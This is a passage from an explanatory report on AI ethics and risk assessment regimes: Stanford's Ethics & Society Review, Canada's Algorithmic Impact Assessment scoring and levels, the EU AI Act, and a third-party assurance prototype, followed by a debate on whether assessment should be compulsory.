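One of the larger proposals was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether the training data would represent a wide range of students. It also pointed out that if the researchers rewarded the tutors for keeping students enrolled, the tutors might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity.

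Other promises were weaker. The panel asked the team behind a workplace stress sensor which design features would address the risk of surveillance by governments and employers. The team wrote mainly about protecting its data, and eventually promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper. The panel accepted this. The papers might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from using a less private version.

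### What the researchers changed

In about a year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

The panel was better at noticing risks than at suggesting remedies. For 26 of the 35 small proposals, it raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned, but it offered specific controls for only six. One medical researcher said that the hard part was "figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is", and that the review had not helped with this.

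Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Overall, 58% reported an influence on their design, compared with 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. The small gap suggests that much of the effect came from writing the statement and reading the comments. However, the sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the overall figure.

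A project described as "influenced" by a review may also have changed very little. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change. One of them, who was studying well-being in buildings, had changed the main research question to focus on privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no change, and one had already collected the data that worried the panel, so the review came too late for that project.

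The survey had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied for the grants partly because of the review. It also left out the six large grants, where the panel had demanded the most.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that its software could also help someone develop a poison. The team promised to monitor how people used the software, but the panel wanted stronger controls. The team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for help. The panel then began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

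This account includes no newer figure for design changes and does not report how many of the promised controls researchers put in place. In 2021 the founders were arranging yearly updates with the funder. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page ethics statement from applicants for about 25 grants of up to $75,000. Researchers must also submit a final report on their findings, impact, plans and publications, but the instructions do not mention promised controls.

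The European Research Council does more to make promises binding. It includes the promised controls in the grant contract for projects with complex ethical issues, according to *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025).

### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's review controls whether a system can launch, not whether it gets funding. It applies to software that makes or supports decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit, even if an official makes the final decision. The rules cover about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They exempt research and tests on sample data, but not pilots that affect real people, so a federal version of Smart Check would have needed an assessment before its pilot.

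A department should fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about controls:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
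| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other controls | 37 | 67 |
| **All control questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. The department deducts 15% from this score only if it earns at least 80% of the points for controls. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level.

Each level has its own duties. These are some of them from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

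| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Must a person make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | No requirement | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Who must approve the launch? | No special approval | No special approval | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

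Systems at level II or above also need a review by at least one qualified expert, and those at level IV by at least two. The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the aims were more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

### How six points can remove a safeguard

Suppose a department plans software to decide who gets a grant for adapting their home after an injury. The software scores 14 points for the project, 8 for the system, 10 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 28 for impact and 28 for data. The total is 94 out of 169, or 56%, which is level III.

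The department earns 56 of the 77 points for controls (73%), so it gets no deduction. Under the 2023 duties, an official must make the final decision on each application, and the deputy head must approve the launch.

The team then consults more people and improves its records, which earns six more points. It now has 62 out of 77, just over 80%, and can deduct 15% from the raw score:

94 × 0.85 = 79.9

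This is 47% of 169, so the system drops to level II. The software can now reject applicants without an official looking at their cases, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. The extra controls may be useful, but better records do not replace a person who can notice that an applicant has misunderstood the form. The same drop can happen to any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58%.

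Missing information can have the same effect. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about controls, because the department gets no credit for a control it is unsure about, but for questions about risk it can make the system's risk score too low. If the team did not know the answers to data questions worth 10 points, its original raw score would drop to 84, just under 50%, and the system would again be at level II. The second assessment should correct this, but by then the team may have built the system without a role for an official.

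The totals also depend on the maximum points for each area. The data area can add more points than the impact area, which includes effects on people's rights, health and income. Even a system with the maximum 52 points for impact needs about 35 more from other areas to reach level III.

### What the published assessments reveal

Departments have to publish their results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a machine-learning tool for prioritising claims that scored 30 points, which put it at level I. It therefore needed no expert review, and the department did not have to tell clients about it. That may be reasonable for software that only changes the order of a queue, but the score that exempted the tool from outside review was based on the department's own answers.

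Publishing assessments can help the people affected by the decisions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that, in studying how Canada's assessment had developed, World Privacy Forum (2024) researchers spoke to an immigration lawyer who uses published assessments to understand the software involved in his clients' cases.

The evidence on completeness and timing comes mostly from the government's own reviews. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication and expert review among the challenges. The 2023 directive requires departments to publish the assessment and the experts' findings before launch. Stakeholders consulted by the Secretariat asked for better, easier-to-find assessments, stronger oversight, and a check on whether the existing requirements worked.

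These complaints do not show how many assessments were late or incomplete, or whether the process prevented harm. Better records could help show whether it did. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which an official overruled the software. If officials reversed a third of a system's refusals, for example, its original assessment had probably missed something.

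### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act has special rules for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, lending and public benefits.

Under Article 9, the developer of such a system must manage risks throughout the system's life. The developer has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It should first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then add controls for any that remain, and give users the information and training they need. It must also test the system before selling it and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

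Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A bank, for example, would have to describe how it will use a credit-scoring system and how often, whom the system could harm and how, which staff will oversee it, and how customers can complain. It must then notify the authorities of the results.

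Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the amended text sets the current deadlines.

The Act requires risk assessment, but the assessment usually doesn't have to be independent. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, developers of high-risk systems mostly evaluate the risks themselves, except where AI is part of a product that needs an outside safety check. If a developer underestimates a risk, there may therefore be no one to challenge the assessment before launch.

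### A prototype for outside assessors

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that assessors from outside the company review AI systems, much as outside auditors check a company's accounts. The assessors interview everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They examine each stage, from deciding whether to use AI through to monitoring after launch.

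At each stage, the assessors grade both the process and the result as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, they give one grade for whether the team considered how staff do the job now, and another for whether the AI system fits into that work. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means the assessors did not get enough access to judge it.

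The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a private company's tool for labelling business documents, for which they interviewed four employees. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, for which they interviewed seven people.

According to interviews about the document tool, managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The company never used the tool, and an assessment at the start might have saved the cost of building it. At the housing agency, an employee who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

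These trials tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, documentation or performance results, so they could not properly check the outcomes. They looked back at existing projects, one of which the company had already abandoned, and did not interview anyone who needed housing. The six experts they asked for opinions had seen only a ten-minute presentation.

Companies may not want such an assessment. One expert could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with agreeing to it, and the researchers concluded that the necessary incentives do not yet exist. PwC, an accounting firm that could sell such assessments, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the study.

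### Should assessment be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory assessment is that it reaches people who would not volunteer. At Stanford, 92% of the interviewed researchers had never been through another structured ethics review. Among the surveyed researchers whom the panel had cleared without asking for a response, 37% said they would take part again only if they had to. Voluntary reviews inside companies presumably miss many similar people.

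A compulsory review also makes someone answer for the risks. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of harmful uses for its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the panel. Because researchers receive the money only after the review, they have a reason to respond to criticism before they have invested much in a design.

But the same pressure gives them a reason to play down the risks. Many of the early statements at Stanford named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel changed its instructions to require specific controls. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to list risks with their grant applications. Most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety.

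Compulsory assessment can also become box-ticking. One engineer at Stanford described the last round of questions as "a little bit like busy work", because the answers were not going to change the project. Waeiss and colleagues, three of whom help run the review, worry that such processes could become perfunctory checklists as they grow.

They also warn about cost and delay. With two readers per proposal, 400 proposals would require 800 readings by academics who have other jobs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff could do a first check, which might halve the number of proposals the academics read. Canada's levels also save effort by requiring less for low-risk systems, though this depends on departments scoring themselves correctly.

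Some researchers objected to giving a panel the power to refuse funding. They feared the panel would block important work over harms that might never happen, or that scientific merit would have to compete with social benefit. Refusal also may not prevent the harm, because applicants can look for money elsewhere. Other researchers wanted the panel to have this power but use it only after trying to improve the project.

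Approval can also give false reassurance. Several reviewers had approved Smart Check before its pilot showed bias. One Stanford researcher asked how much authority a panel should have if it faces no consequences when a project it approved causes harm.

Scholars also disagree about who should assess the risks. The Knight essay argues that companies lack independence and often lack the expertise to identify harms to society, and that their routines can filter out information regulators need. Other scholars it cites consider self-assessment the only realistic option, because companies have far more technical knowledge and money than governments. An outside assessor can rely on the developer for technical facts and still judge for itself how bad a harm would be.

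Most of these objections support changing compulsory reviews more than abandoning them. The case for a compulsory review is strongest where people cannot avoid the system, as with welfare benefits, and weakest for small projects that are unlikely to affect anyone. Canada could give a risk question a high score until the department knows the answer, and keep a human decision-maker for high-impact systems whatever other controls they have. Stanford's funder could hold back the last tenth of each grant until the researchers show they have put the promised controls in place.
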